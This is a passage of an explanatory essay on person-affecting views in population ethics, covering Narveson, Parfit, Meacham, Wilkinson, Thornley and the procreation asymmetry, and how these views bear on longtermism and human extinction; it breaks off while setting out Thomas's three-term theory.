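# Person-affecting views in population ethics and their challenge to longtermism

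## What do person-affecting views claim?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist, how many people there will be and how well their lives will go. Person-affecting views are a family of positions in population ethics on which what we do matters morally only through its effects on particular people. They imply that, other things equal, we may create people who would have good lives but need not do so. On these views, a couple who could have a happy child and decide not to have wronged no one. The main rival is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, no matter who has it. If person-affecting views are right that failing to create happy people is no loss, then the good lives of people who do not yet exist are a much weaker reason to prevent human extinction than many philosophers suppose.

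### Narveson's argument

Much of the modern debate goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), which tries to answer a stock objection to utilitarianism, the theory that our duties depend on how our acts affect people's happiness. The objection is that if utilitarianism is correct, we have a duty to keep having children for as long as we can, provided that they would be more happy than miserable. Narveson thought this was sophistry. He first separated two possible reasons for having a child, which are that the child would be happy and that having it would benefit others, such as its parents. Effects on others can plainly count, so his argument concerns only the child's own happiness.

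Narveson read Bentham and Mill as saying that everyone should be as happy as possible, whereas the critics assume that utilitarians want the greatest total of happiness. He argued that the logical form of this principle is "if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible." Such a duty is breached only if someone exists and is less happy than they could be. A childless couple does not breach it, because they have no son whom they are failing to make happy.

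Narveson illustrates the mistake with the imaginary country of Fervia, whose king announces that something is about to raise the general happiness of the Fervians. He means that a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the country. The average rises, but no Fervian is any happier; the king has only changed the group he is averaging over. Narveson claims that adding a happy child to the world involves the same fallacy. The existing population is as happy as it was, and the child is happy but not *happier*, since there is no earlier or alternative state in which this child was less happy.

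J. J. C. Smart, a committed utilitarian, admitted that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million equally happy ones. Narveson answers that this preference is a matter of taste. He argues that moral reasons come from people who stand to gain or lose, so a duty to create people would be a duty to create occasions for duty. He points out that we believe we must keep our promises but do not conclude that we must make as many as we can. The analogy works for anyone who already thinks people have a claim to welfare, as they have a claim to what they were promised. Smart would presumably say that it is also simply good for there to be more happiness, which the analogy does not address.

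In *Moral problems of population* (1973), Narveson summed up the position in a slogan that Broome calls famous in *Should We Value Population?* (2005): "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The label "person-affecting" came into use alongside the slogan. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Derek Parfit described Narveson as rejecting an "impersonal" principle, such as that we ought to increase happiness, for a "person-affecting" one, such as that it is better to do what affects people for the better.

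### Where the total view disagrees

In this example, Ann exists, and Ben will exist only if someone creates him. The numbers stand for lifetime welfare, and any life above zero is worth living.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | does not exist | 60 |
| Ann gains | 70 | does not exist | 70 |
| Ben exists | 60 | 50 | 110 |

On the total view, "Ben exists" is best by a wide margin, since his 50 units count as much as 50 more for Ann would. Narveson's principle favours "Ann gains", the only outcome in which anyone's life goes better than it otherwise would. Both imply that helping Ann is better than no change, but only the total view implies that creating Ben is too.

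The person-affecting verdict that "Ben exists" is no better than "No change" rests on two premises, and a critic may reject either. The first, the person-affecting restriction, is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some person. The second is that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. Ann's welfare is 60 in both outcomes, so neither is better for her. Ben's welfare is 50 in "Ben exists", but he never exists in "No change", so by the second premise existing is not better for him. Since "Ben exists" is not better for either of them, the restriction implies that it is not an improvement.

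The usual defence of the second premise depends on what it means to benefit someone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says roughly that we benefit a person if it would have been worse for that person had we not acted, and it would not have been worse for Ben had we not created him. Parfit thought this defensible, but he also thought it defensible to say that creating someone can benefit them. A reader who accepts that claim can keep the restriction and still call Ben's existence an improvement because it is better for Ben. The restriction alone therefore does not settle whether we have reason to create happy people.

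Neutrality is the claim that adding a person with a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse in itself. The "not better" half follows from the two premises. The "not worse" half also requires the premise that never existing is not better for a person than a good life, which few would dispute. However, Broome showed that "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good". Suppose Ben could exist at 50 or at 20, with Ann at 60 in every outcome. If both outcomes with Ben were as good as "No change", they would be as good as each other. But the outcome with Ben at 50 is better than the one with Ben at 20, because it is better for him and no worse for Ann. So anyone who is neutral about a range of good lives needs a third relation, in which neither outcome is better but the two are not equally good.

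Broome shared the intuition but eventually rejected it as a claim about goodness, while allowing that it might be defensible as a claim about what we ought to do. That leaves some room for person-affecting views, which concern what we may do. One can hold that nobody has to create Ben and still grant that his life would be a good thing. Narveson came to accept something similar. In *Population and Having Children Now*, written decades later and after he had given up utilitarianism, he still denied that parents benefit a child by creating it. But he answered "of course!" to the question of whether good lives are a good thing, and so a reason for creating them. He continued to reject any right to compel people to have children for the sake of the happiness those children would enjoy.

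### Whose welfare counts

Person-affecting views differ on which people count. A presentist view counts only people who exist now. Others count necessary people, meaning everyone who will exist whichever option we choose, and leave out contingent people, who will exist on some options but not others. Ann is both present and necessary, and Ben is neither, so the two approaches agree about the example in the table.

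An example of Parfit's shows how presentist views differ from views that count necessary people. A man leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. Had he buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed. The child does not exist when the man drops the glass, so on a presentist view the wound gives him no reason to take care. But the child will exist whatever he does, so on a view that counts necessary people the wound counts in full. Parfit compares the case with shooting an arrow into a distant wood where it hits somebody. Neither the victim's distance nor the archer's inability to identify the victim is an excuse, and Parfit sees no reason to treat distance in time more leniently. This seems right, and it makes the presentist view very hard to accept as a general account of what we owe to later generations.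 Narveson wavers on whether people must exist now to count. He writes that the people who count are "alive, breathing, and acting now", then adds "or at any rate in their lifetimes", and concedes in a note that some of them may be in the future.

If we count everyone who will in fact exist, whether Ben counts depends on the decision his parents are trying to make. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes the resulting circle for a child whose life would be bad. While the child is merely possible, its interests do not count, so the parents may create it. Once they decide to, it becomes a future person whose interests do count, so they ought not to create it. If they then change their minds, the child is merely possible again, and they may create it. Views that count only necessary people avoid this circle, because a change of mind cannot make anyone necessary. However, many choices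 alter who will later exist (the source of the non-identity problem), so there may be fewer necessary people the further ahead we look.

### The attraction and the doubt

The main attraction of these views is that not creating someone leaves no one with a complaint. Ann can complain if she doesn't get her extra 10 units, but if Ben is never created, he isn't there to complain about missing out.

Ordinary practice fits this thought fairly well. In Broome's example, people whom a safer road saves from an early death go on to have children, who have children of their own, and eventually the descendants' total welfare far exceeds that of the people saved. Yet Broome knew of no economist who included the descendants when putting a practical value on safety. A shortage of resources doesn't explain the omission. If new people on average reduce the welfare of the rest of us by more than their own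 lives are worth, the same must be true of people already here, and we should be pleased to lose them, yet we spend heavily on keeping them alive.

A simple objection is that a future life can contain everything that makes ours worth having, such as friendship, work and the enjoyment of a good day. If these things make it good that we exist, they seem to give us some reason to create another life that contains them. Replying that creating no one leaves no victim does not meet the objection, because supporters of the total view do not claim that it leaves one. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer holds that adding happy people makes the world better in one respect, and that we have a lot of reason to settle other planets and create trillions of happy lives, about as much as we would have to prevent trillions of miserable ones. He reaches this conclusion largely because he finds no adequate defence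 of the view that adding miserable people is bad while adding happy people is not good. The corresponding claim about duty, that we ought not to create bad lives but are not required to create good ones, is called the procreation asymmetry.

### Do most people share the intuition?

Broome took neutrality to be our most common intuition. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Population ethical intuitions* as part of a series of nine online experiments. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral, at 0 on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss). They rated how much better or worse adding one person would make the world, from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good") to 7 ("much better"). Each participant considered a newcomer at 0, one at +100 and one at −100. A follow-up with 369 participants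 used either an empty world or a world of ten billion neutral people, and showed each participant either the happy or the unhappy newcomer before the neutral one.

| World before the addition | Happy person added | Neutral person added | Unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| No people | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

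Neutrality implies that the happy newcomer should score 4. The average score was clearly higher than that in all three worlds, and participants judged the happy addition about as good as they judged the unhappy one bad. They did not seem baffled by the question, since fewer than 2 per cent in the follow-up chose the option that it made no sense or that they did not know.

The newcomer at +100 also raised the average welfare of a world that stood at 0, or set the average in an empty one, and a separate experiment suggests that people give averages a lot of weight. Caviola and colleagues asked 482 participants to compare a civilisation of 1,000 people with one of 2,000. In the happy version, the first held 1,000 people at +100, and the second held the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at +10. Participants tended to prefer the smaller one, with a mean rating of 2.71 when told to go by intuition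 and 3.39 when told to reflect (4 again meant "equally good"). This doesn't support neutrality, since it makes the extra lives a change for the worse. But it does suggest that people like the simple case partly because of the higher average.

Population size also affected participants' preferences. In another experiment, they preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but on balance preferred one billion to ten billion. Some worried about overcrowding, although the instructions ruled it out.

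The participants also judged how good a world is, not what anyone ought to do. Caviola and colleagues note that people might regard creating a happy person as good but not required, which is all that a person-affecting view needs. So the results are stronger evidence against neutrality as a common intuition about value than against the permission not to have children. David Reinstein, who summarised two evaluations of the paper for the review platform The Unjournal, called it a strong start that needs follow-up. One of the evaluators, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the result because he expects answers to depend on which populations are on offer.

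### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that, in at least some of our most important decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. When the aim is to prevent human extinction, the argument has three steps:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today, and their welfare matters no less for coming later.
2. It is better, other things equal, that these people exist and have good lives than that they never exist. (Neutrality attacks this step.)
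3. We can now make it more likely that humanity survives and that those lives come about, and so much is at stake that in some decisions this outweighs everything else.

The broken glass example supports the first step's claim about timing. Parfit also argues against discounting later harms by calculating that, at a rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. A defender of neutrality can accept both points. The welfare of people who will exist anyway matters whatever century they live in, and the case for improving their lives does not depend on the second step. Preventing extinction is different, because most of the people in question will exist only if the work succeeds. If extinction came in our lifetimes, person-affecting views would count the deaths of everyone now alive, but not the absence of the good lives that would have followed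 over the centuries. Narveson drew this conclusion himself on the last page of his 1967 paper, where he asked whether a universe containing people would be morally better than one containing none. He thought it would not be, "as such", and allowed that we may well prefer the universe with people in it, though not on moral grounds.

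## What do these views say when a choice changes who will exist?

A choice can change who will exist even if it doesn't prevent an extinction. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had waited a month, the egg would have been different, and even an hour's delay would probably have let a different sperm reach it. They would then have had another child instead of us. A large policy, such as a change in how a country produces its energy, affects where people work, whom they meet and when they go to bed, so it soon affects which children they have. Those children then have children of their own. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, concludes that any action with widespread and lasting effects will make the population almost entirely different several centuries later.

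### Depletion

Parfit used this fact in *Reasons and Persons* to construct a case he called Depletion. A community can either deplete certain resources or conserve them. If it depletes them, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries and then much lower for many centuries, because people will have to find alternatives. Suppose that everyone's life is worth living either way. Most of us think that the community has a strong reason to conserve. But consider what follows from the person-affecting restriction and the premise that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing:

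1. People alive now are slightly better off under Depletion, so Conservation is not better for them.
2. The people who would live in the lean centuries after Depletion would never exist under Conservation. Their lives are worth living, so Conservation is not better for them either.
3. The people who would live in those centuries under Conservation never exist under Depletion. Since existing cannot be better for them than never existing, Conservation is not better for them.
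4. Conservation is therefore better for nobody, and by the restriction it is not a better outcome.

Choices that change who will exist raise the non-identity problem. *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases* (Johansson 2018) describes the typical small-scale version, in which someone creates a person with low but positive welfare when they could have created a much happier one. There seem to be strong moral reasons against doing this, but the person created is no worse off than they would otherwise have been.

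Person-affecting views are attractive mainly because they imply that not creating someone leaves no one with a complaint. The problem arises because Depletion leaves no one with a complaint either. The problem also widens the conflict with longtermism. If almost everyone alive a few centuries from now would not have existed had we chosen differently, the case for improving future lives is in doubt, along with the case for preventing extinction.

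### Narrow and wide views

Suppose we can create Amy at welfare 1 or Bobby at welfare 100. A narrow view permits either. A wide view requires us to create Bobby if we are going to create one of them, though we may still create neither.

Philosophers who accept the narrow verdict include David Heyd, Melinda Roberts, David Boonin, Andreas Mogensen and Joe Horton. Boonin shares the intuition against it but thinks the intuition is mistaken. Caspar Hare, Christopher Meacham and Johann Frick defend wide views, as did Parfit in a 2017 paper, and some versions of Teruji Thomas's theory of the procreation asymmetry also imply the wide verdict. Defenders of wide views have to explain why Bobby's possible happiness matters when the alternative is Amy but not when it is nobody.

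In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham starts with a rule for measuring harm. For each person who exists in an outcome, the shortfall is the highest welfare they have in any available outcome, counting 0 where they don't exist, minus their welfare in this one. The harm an option does is the sum of these shortfalls, and an option is permissible if no other option does less harm.

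On its own, this rule gives the narrow verdict. In another of Parfit's examples, a 14-year-old girl has a child, who gets a hard start in life. If she had waited until she was 21, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Meacham puts the mother's welfare at 10 either way, the first child's at 5 and the later child's at 10. Each child, if born, has the highest welfare available to that child, so neither option harms anyone.

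Meacham changes the verdict by changing whom we compare with whom. For each pair of outcomes, he matches people in the first with people in the second, under four conditions:

1. Nobody has more than one match, and no two people share a match.
2. People who already exist at the time of the choice match themselves.
3. As many people as possible have a match.
4. If several matchings meet the first three conditions, we use one that makes the harm done by the first outcome as small as possible.

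The girl matches herself, and the third condition then pairs the two possible children. The child with welfare 5 has a match with welfare 10, so having a child at age 14 does 5 units of harm. Waiting does none, so the girl ought to wait.

The method works for Depletion as well. Suppose there are 10 present people and 100 future ones, with these levels of welfare:

| Option | 10 present people | 100 future people |
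|---|---|---|
| Deplete | 62 | 30 |
| Conserve | 60 | 60 |

The two rows contain different future people, but the third condition pairs people in one row with people in the other. Depletion leaves each of 100 people 30 units short, which is 3,000 units of harm. Conservation leaves each of 10 people 2 units short, which is 20 units of harm, so the community must conserve.

If Conservation led to 150 future people instead, the additional 50 would have no match and would make no difference to the harm either option does. The same is true of all future people if the alternative is extinction. On Meacham's view, we therefore have strong reasons to leave a good world for whoever comes after us, but the good lives future people would have give us no reason to ensure that anyone does. This combination will appeal to many people who care about the climate but feel no duty to keep the species going.

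The view also avoids the total view's implication that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If we can create either ten people at welfare level 100 or a vast number at level 1, ten of the vast number have matches at 100. Each of those ten is 99 units worse off than their match, so creating the vast population does 990 units of harm, while creating the smaller population does none.

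The child with a life at 5 could never have had a life at 10, but Meacham's matching rule still counts 5 units of harm, as if that child had lost something. Meacham replies that we naturally think this way, since our first reaction is that waiting would be better for "her child". He also grants that it would not be unreasonable to call his view only "person-affecting-ish". The view gives up part of the idea that made person-affecting views attractive, which is that a moral complaint must belong to a particular person who could have been better off.

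### What it costs to deny that the better future is better

Some critics of longtermism, including Kieran Setiya and Michael Plant, appeal to the fact that benefiting present people instead of bringing about a better future can be better for some people and worse for no one. Wilkinson argues that denying that the better future is the better outcome leads to serious problems. His simplest proof uses one present person, P, and two future people in each outcome. In the table, 1 stands for a great life and 0 for an okay life that is still worth living.

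| Outcome | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Great future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Reshuffled | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The proof needs three principles. Anonymity means that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same number of people at the same levels of welfare, whoever those people are. Same-Person Pareto applies only when exactly the same people exist in both outcomes. In that case, one outcome is better if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off, and the two are equally good if everyone has the same welfare in both. Transitivity means that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

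"Great future" and "Reshuffled" each contain two great lives and one okay life, so they are equally good by Anonymity. "Reshuffled" contains the same people as "Great present" and is better for Q, so it is better than "Great present" by Same-Person Pareto. By transitivity, "Great future" is also better than "Great present".

A person-affecting theorist will probably reject Anonymity, since it ignores who gains and who loses. So Wilkinson gives a second proof that replaces it with Same-Number Comparability, the principle that when two outcomes contain the same number of people, one is better or they are equally good. This proof brings in a sixth person, U, and two new outcomes:

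| Outcome | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Great future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Third outcome | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Improved present | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |

"Great present" and "Great future" have only P in common, and P does better in the first. The critic's claim is that great lives for different people can't make up for this, so "Great future" is not better. "Great future" and "Third outcome" have only S in common, and S does better in "Great future", so "Third outcome" is not better than "Great future". For the same reason, because of Q, "Great present" is not better than "Third outcome". (It makes no difference that S and Q lived in the future in the original case, because Same-Person Pareto ignores dates.)

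If the three outcomes are comparable, each is at least as good as the next in a circle, so by transitivity all three are equally good. If R's life in "Great present" is then improved from okay to great, the resulting "Improved present" is better than "Great present" and therefore better than "Third outcome". But "Third outcome" and "Improved present" have the same pattern as the original pair, since Q does better in "Third outcome" and two different people have great lives in "Improved present". The critic therefore has to deny that "Improved present" is better than "Third outcome", which contradicts the earlier conclusion that it is.

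To escape both proofs, a critic must give up Same-Person Pareto, or transitivity, or both Anonymity and Same-Number Comparability. Wilkinson finds Same-Number Comparability much harder to deny than Anonymity. Giving up Anonymity and Same-Number Comparability still looks like the most natural option, since neutrality already requires Broome's third relation between outcomes. But then the critic can say only that neither "Great present" nor "Great future" is better. The stronger claim, that "Great present" is better because it is better for P and worse for no one, makes the ranking circular, since the same reasoning makes "Great future" better than "Third outcome" because of S, and "Third outcome" better than "Great present" because of Q.

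In practice, a choice that improves the future will also change how many people live in it. To cover larger populations, Wilkinson adds a premise he calls Benign Excellent Addition. If a change would be an improvement, then making that change and also adding a person with an extremely good life is at least as good as making no change. For example, by the earlier reasoning, a future in which P has 0 and two other people have 1 and 0.5 is better than "Great present". Raising the 0.5 to 1 is an improvement, so by the new premise, raising it and adding another person at 1 gives a future at least as good as the first. This larger future is therefore also better than "Great present".

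Some defenders of neutrality can resist the premise, even though it sounds mild. If adding a person can leave two outcomes unranked, they might remain unranked when someone else also gains a little. The extended proof also assumes that both outcomes contain future people, so it covers a choice between a smaller future and a larger one, but not a choice between a future and immediate extinction.

These proofs concern outcomes that are certain to happen, whereas most attempts to help the distant future will probably fail. Wilkinson moves from certainty to a 1 in 1,000 chance in small steps. Each step slightly lowers the probability of a good future and vastly raises the welfare of the people in it. If every step is an improvement, then by transitivity a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fantastic future can be better than a certain benefit to everyone alive. A critic who denies that every step is an improvement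 must hold that at some point no gain in welfare, however large, is worth a tiny loss of probability.

These arguments are about which outcomes are better, so someone can accept Wilkinson's conclusion and still hold that we are permitted to choose the worse outcome. They could then keep a person-affecting view about permissions, but they would be conceding that longtermism could be true as a claim about what is best.

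### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley (2024) argues directly about which choices are permissible in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He also posted a summary, *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024), on the Effective Altruism Forum under the initials EJT.

Against narrow views, Thornley adds a third option to the choice between Amy and Bobby:

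| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | does not exist |
| Bobby alone | does not exist | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

With only the first two options, a narrow view permits either. With all three, it must give at least one of these verdicts:

- **"Amy alone" is permissible.** But "Both" is better for Amy, adds only a good life and is perfectly equal.
- **"Both" is permissible.** But it is far worse for Bobby than "Bobby alone", and all it offers in return is a mediocre life for Amy. Bobby's welfare in "Bobby alone" could be as high as we like.
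- **Only "Bobby alone" is permissible.** Then adding "Both" makes it wrong to choose "Amy alone", even though "Both" is itself wrong.

Thornley compares the last verdict to a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, offered apple or blueberry pie, orders apple. The waiter returns to say there is also cherry, and Morgenbesser replies that in that case he'll have the blueberry.

The last verdict seems the least bad of the three, and a narrow view can explain it. On Meacham's measure of harm, without his matching, "Amy alone" does 9 units of harm because Amy could have had 10, "Both" does 90 because Bobby could have had 100, and "Bobby alone" does none. The new option gives Amy a complaint she did not have before, whereas cherry pie gives nobody a reason to stop preferring apple. One commenter on the forum similarly replied that the pattern is unsurprising to anyone who already finds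 the reasons behind narrow views persuasive. It is still odd that an impermissible option can make another option wrong.

Another commenter objected that Amy and Bobby are hypothetical, so we should describe the options only as creating one person at 1, one person at 100 or two people at 10. Thornley answered by describing the choice as one about which eggs and sperm to combine, and argued that the same three verdicts remain the only ones available.

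Wide views avoid this problem because they forbid "Amy alone" from the start. But they face a different problem if we first decide whether to create Amy at 1 and later decide whether to create Bobby at 100. On any person-affecting view, each birth is optional when considered separately. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as choosing Amy over Bobby, which a wide view forbids.

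Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing. A wide view might permit us to pull both in turn. But if someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, the view forbids pulling them. It is hard to see why tying them together should matter.

Alternatively, a wide view might forbid the sequence. Then a friend who asks whether to have a child needs to tell us about their past decisions. If they once had a child with a worse life than this one would have, they must have the new child. If they once declined to have a child with an even better life, they must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be. A compromise would be to forbid the sequence only if the person foresaw the second choice, or intended from the start to decline it. Thornley argues that no compromise can avoid the difficulty:

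1. With the levers tied, a wide view forbids pulling both.
2. If tying them makes no moral difference, pulling both in turn is also wrong, so anyone who has pulled the left lever must not pull the right.
3. If past choices make no moral difference, it is wrong to pull the right lever even for someone who left the other alone.
4. Pulling the right lever is simply declining to create Bobby, so we are required to create him. Every person-affecting view denies this.

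Michael St Jules replied in the comments that this dependence is acceptable, because what we may do depends on which options remain. Before we start, a plan that ends with Amy alone is wrong, since we could have had Bobby alone. Once Amy exists, Bobby alone is no longer possible, and we may decline to create him. Any mistake came earlier, when we created Amy without committing ourselves to creating Bobby. St Jules compared this to Parfit's example of a stranded hitchhiker who will get a lift only if the driver believes he will pay on arrival. The hitchhiker needs to commit in advance to paying, although he would have no reason to pay once he reached town.

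Thornley answered that the hitchhiker has a good reason to bind himself, because doing so is best for him, but committing ourselves to create Bobby is not better for Amy. If it is better for Bobby, that seems to be because existing is better for him than never existing, and then it is hard to deny that we should create him even when Amy is not involved. If we can't bind ourselves, the view still has to make the second decision depend on our past or on the string.

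St Jules's reply does show where defenders of a wide view can resist the argument. The second step assumes that if the sequence is wrong, the wrong lies in the second pull, and he places it in the first. But past choices usually change our duties by giving someone a claim on us, as a promise does, and creating Amy gives Bobby no claim. *It's good to create happy people*, a later forum essay that draws heavily on Thornley's summary, calls the case against person-affecting views about as strong as the case against any view in philosophy. That seems overstated, since defenders of a narrow view can explain its oddest verdict and defenders of a wide view can place the mistake in the first choice. Even if the dilemma succeeds, it shows only that we must create happy people when other things are equal, not how much we must sacrifice to do so.

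Thornley makes a separate argument in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (*Ergo*, 2026). In the example, Anna can either live an ordinary life with 80 units of welfare, or live until she has had 70 units and then split into two people, each continuous with her and each with 100 units to come. If the two count as extra people whose good lives give us no reason to act, a person-affecting view can imply that we shouldn't split Anna, even though splitting seems better for her. If their welfare counts in full, the view can require us to split people into vast numbers of people with lives barely worth living, much as the total view can require us to create such people.

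## Can bad lives count against creating people if good lives do not count in favour?

Some lives contain so much suffering that they are not worth living, and almost everyone thinks it wrong to knowingly create a person who will have such a life. Jeff McMahan named the procreation asymmetry in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981). On his formulation, we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be "worse than no life at all", but the fact that a person's life would be worth living gives us no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create them.

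The premises behind neutrality do not justify treating bad lives differently from good ones. If existing at a welfare level of 50 cannot be better for Ben than never existing, because we cannot compare a life with no life at all, then existing at −50 cannot be worse for him. The person-affecting restriction then implies that not creating Ben is no better than creating him to live in agony. Simple neutrality therefore makes bad lives neutral too, and a person-affecting theorist needs a further reason to count them against creating people.

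Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, shows how odd the difference is with the case of an existing person whose life will be neutral overall unless we step in. We have a reason not to make that life bad, and we also have a reason, perhaps a weaker one, to make it good. Yet according to the asymmetry, when we decide whether to create someone, the fact that their life would be good gives us no reason to create them. Intuition won't settle the matter, because people disagree. In a study by Spears (2020), nearly three-quarters of participants said there is a reason to create a person just because that person would be happy. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid, though he grants elsewhere that not everyone shares the asymmetry intuition.

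### Complaints

The usual defence is that a person with a bad life can complain that we created them, whereas a person we never create cannot complain about anything. This requires that people can sometimes have a complaint even if we didn't make them worse off than they would have been. Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* that it is wrong, other things equal, to do what would be either worse for people or simply bad for them, and a life of agony is bad for whoever lives it. Meacham gets the same result by counting non-existence as a welfare level of zero when he measures harm.

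The defence also handles Aaron's case of the existing person. If we could easily make that person's neutral life good but don't, they have a complaint, so we have a reason to help them.

Timothy Sprigge objected that if a miserable child has grounds for complaint, a happy child has grounds for gratitude. Pummer also notes, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, that one might accuse the person-affecting view of relying on an asymmetry between complaints and gratitude. A defender can answer that morality is mainly about not wronging people, and that nobody has a duty to earn thanks. This view is reasonable, but anyone who thinks that good lives give us reasons to create them will reject it, so it does little to settle the dispute.

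### Frick's conditional reasons

In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) rejects the view that welfare is something to promote, so that more of it is better. He argues that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on those people existing, much as our reasons to do what we promised are conditional on having promised. He builds on Narveson's comparison with promises, which also has a negative side, since we have a reason not to make a promise that we would break.

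The position of the "if" matters. On the reading Aaron calls narrow-scope, if I create a person, I have a reason to make her happy. This implies nothing about whether I should create her. This reading may not even rule out creating a child with incurable pain, because nobody could make that child happy, and some philosophers think we cannot have a reason to do the impossible.

Frick uses a wide-scope reading instead: I have a reason to ensure that *if I create a person, she is happy*. The whole conditional is now the thing to make true, and there are three possibilities:

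- I create nobody. The conditional is true, because I have not done what its first half describes.
- I create a happy person. The conditional is true.
- I create a miserable person. The conditional is false.

I therefore have a reason not to create the miserable person, even if her misery is incurable, but no reason to create the happy person rather than nobody. Frick adds that if I am going to create one of two people, I should create the happier one, just as I should make whichever of two promises I would keep more fully if I am going to make one of them. His view is therefore a wide one.

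Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this account more plausible than earlier ones, but argue that it relies on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect reaffirms the original. One reason to think so is that a supporter of the total view could say that we have a reason to ensure that happy people exist, which would give us a reason to create Ben. Frick needs grounds for preferring his conditional, and the comparison with promises supplies them only if welfare is like promise-keeping in the relevant way. His account does show that the two halves of the asymmetry are consistent with each other.

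### Adding a bad life along with good ones

Any large population will include some people whose lives are bad, so a theory of the asymmetry has to cover groups. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) tests theories on cases like the two in this table. In Thomas's talk on the paper, Adam represents the present generation, and Eve, Cain and Abel are possible future people.

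| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain | Abel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | – | – | – |
| Mixed addition | 10 | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Costly addition | 9 | 9 | 9 | – |

Abel has a complaint under "Mixed addition" and nobody has one under "Status quo", so the complaint defence seems to forbid creating the three of them, although two would have very good lives and Abel's would be only slightly bad. In 2004 Nils Holtug drew the same conclusion for humanity as a whole. If the last people on Earth could have billions of descendants, a few of them would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against having descendants, but the happiness of all the others would not count in favour, so it would be better to let humanity die out.

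Thomas avoids this conclusion by using the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. For example, my own interests can justify keeping both my kidneys, but they don't require me to. The good lives of Eve and Cain cannot require us to create the group, but they can justify creating it despite Abel's bad life. We may then choose either option.

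Holtug's argument concerns which outcome is better, and Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, answers it on those terms. It assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing adds up to a bad thing, which defenders of the asymmetry have independent grounds to deny. Take three outcomes:

| Outcome | Existing person | First newcomer | Second newcomer |
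|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad, one good | 5 | −1 | 5 |

"One bad, one good" is plausibly better than "Two modest lives", since the same people exist and the second newcomer gains more than the first loses. If "Nobody added" were better than "One bad, one good", it would therefore also be better than "Two modest lives". But neutrality implies that it is not better than "Two modest lives", which only adds two good lives. So adding a bad life along with a good one need not make things worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can neutralize bad things.

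Greedy neutrality can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Suppose that we add a person with welfare 1 and the existing person's welfare rises from 5 to 6. This seems an improvement. But it would be better still to leave the existing person at 5 and give the newcomer 5, and neutrality implies that this is not better than adding nobody. So the outcome with 6 and 1 is not better than adding nobody either. In *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, Frick (2014) argues that the asymmetry is compatible with a moral concern for humanity's long-term survival. Mogensen agrees that we can look for other values that survival would serve, but warns that greedy neutrality might cancel them. On his account, the asymmetry does not favour ending humanity, but it may prevent us from saying that extinction would be worse.

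### May new people impose a cost?

Under "Costly addition", all the new lives are good, but Adam falls from 10 to 9. Adam therefore has a complaint, whereas nobody has one under "Status quo". On a hard view, we must not add the new people, while on a soft view we may choose either option. More generally, a hard view forbids adding good lives if this lowers the average welfare of people who would exist anyway, and a typical soft view permits it as long as total welfare doesn't fall.

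The hard verdict fits the common rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion. It also fits an example from Melinda Roberts, in which we can either feed a starving child or create a new, happy child. Most of us would feed the starving child and think we had to.

The soft verdict has a theoretical advantage. If the good lives of Eve and Cain can justify creating Abel with a bad life, it is puzzling that they cannot justify taking a single unit from Adam. Thomas leaves the question open and builds four theories, one for each combination of narrow or wide with hard or soft. He suspects that the wide, hard theory is the most popular.

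### A theory with three terms

His wide, hard theory compares two options by adding up three numbers. Call the option with at least as many people A and the other B. Suppose that A has *a* contingent people with average welfare *u*, and B has *b* contingent people with average welfare *v*. The terms are:

1. **Necessary people:** their total welfare in A minus their total welfare in B.
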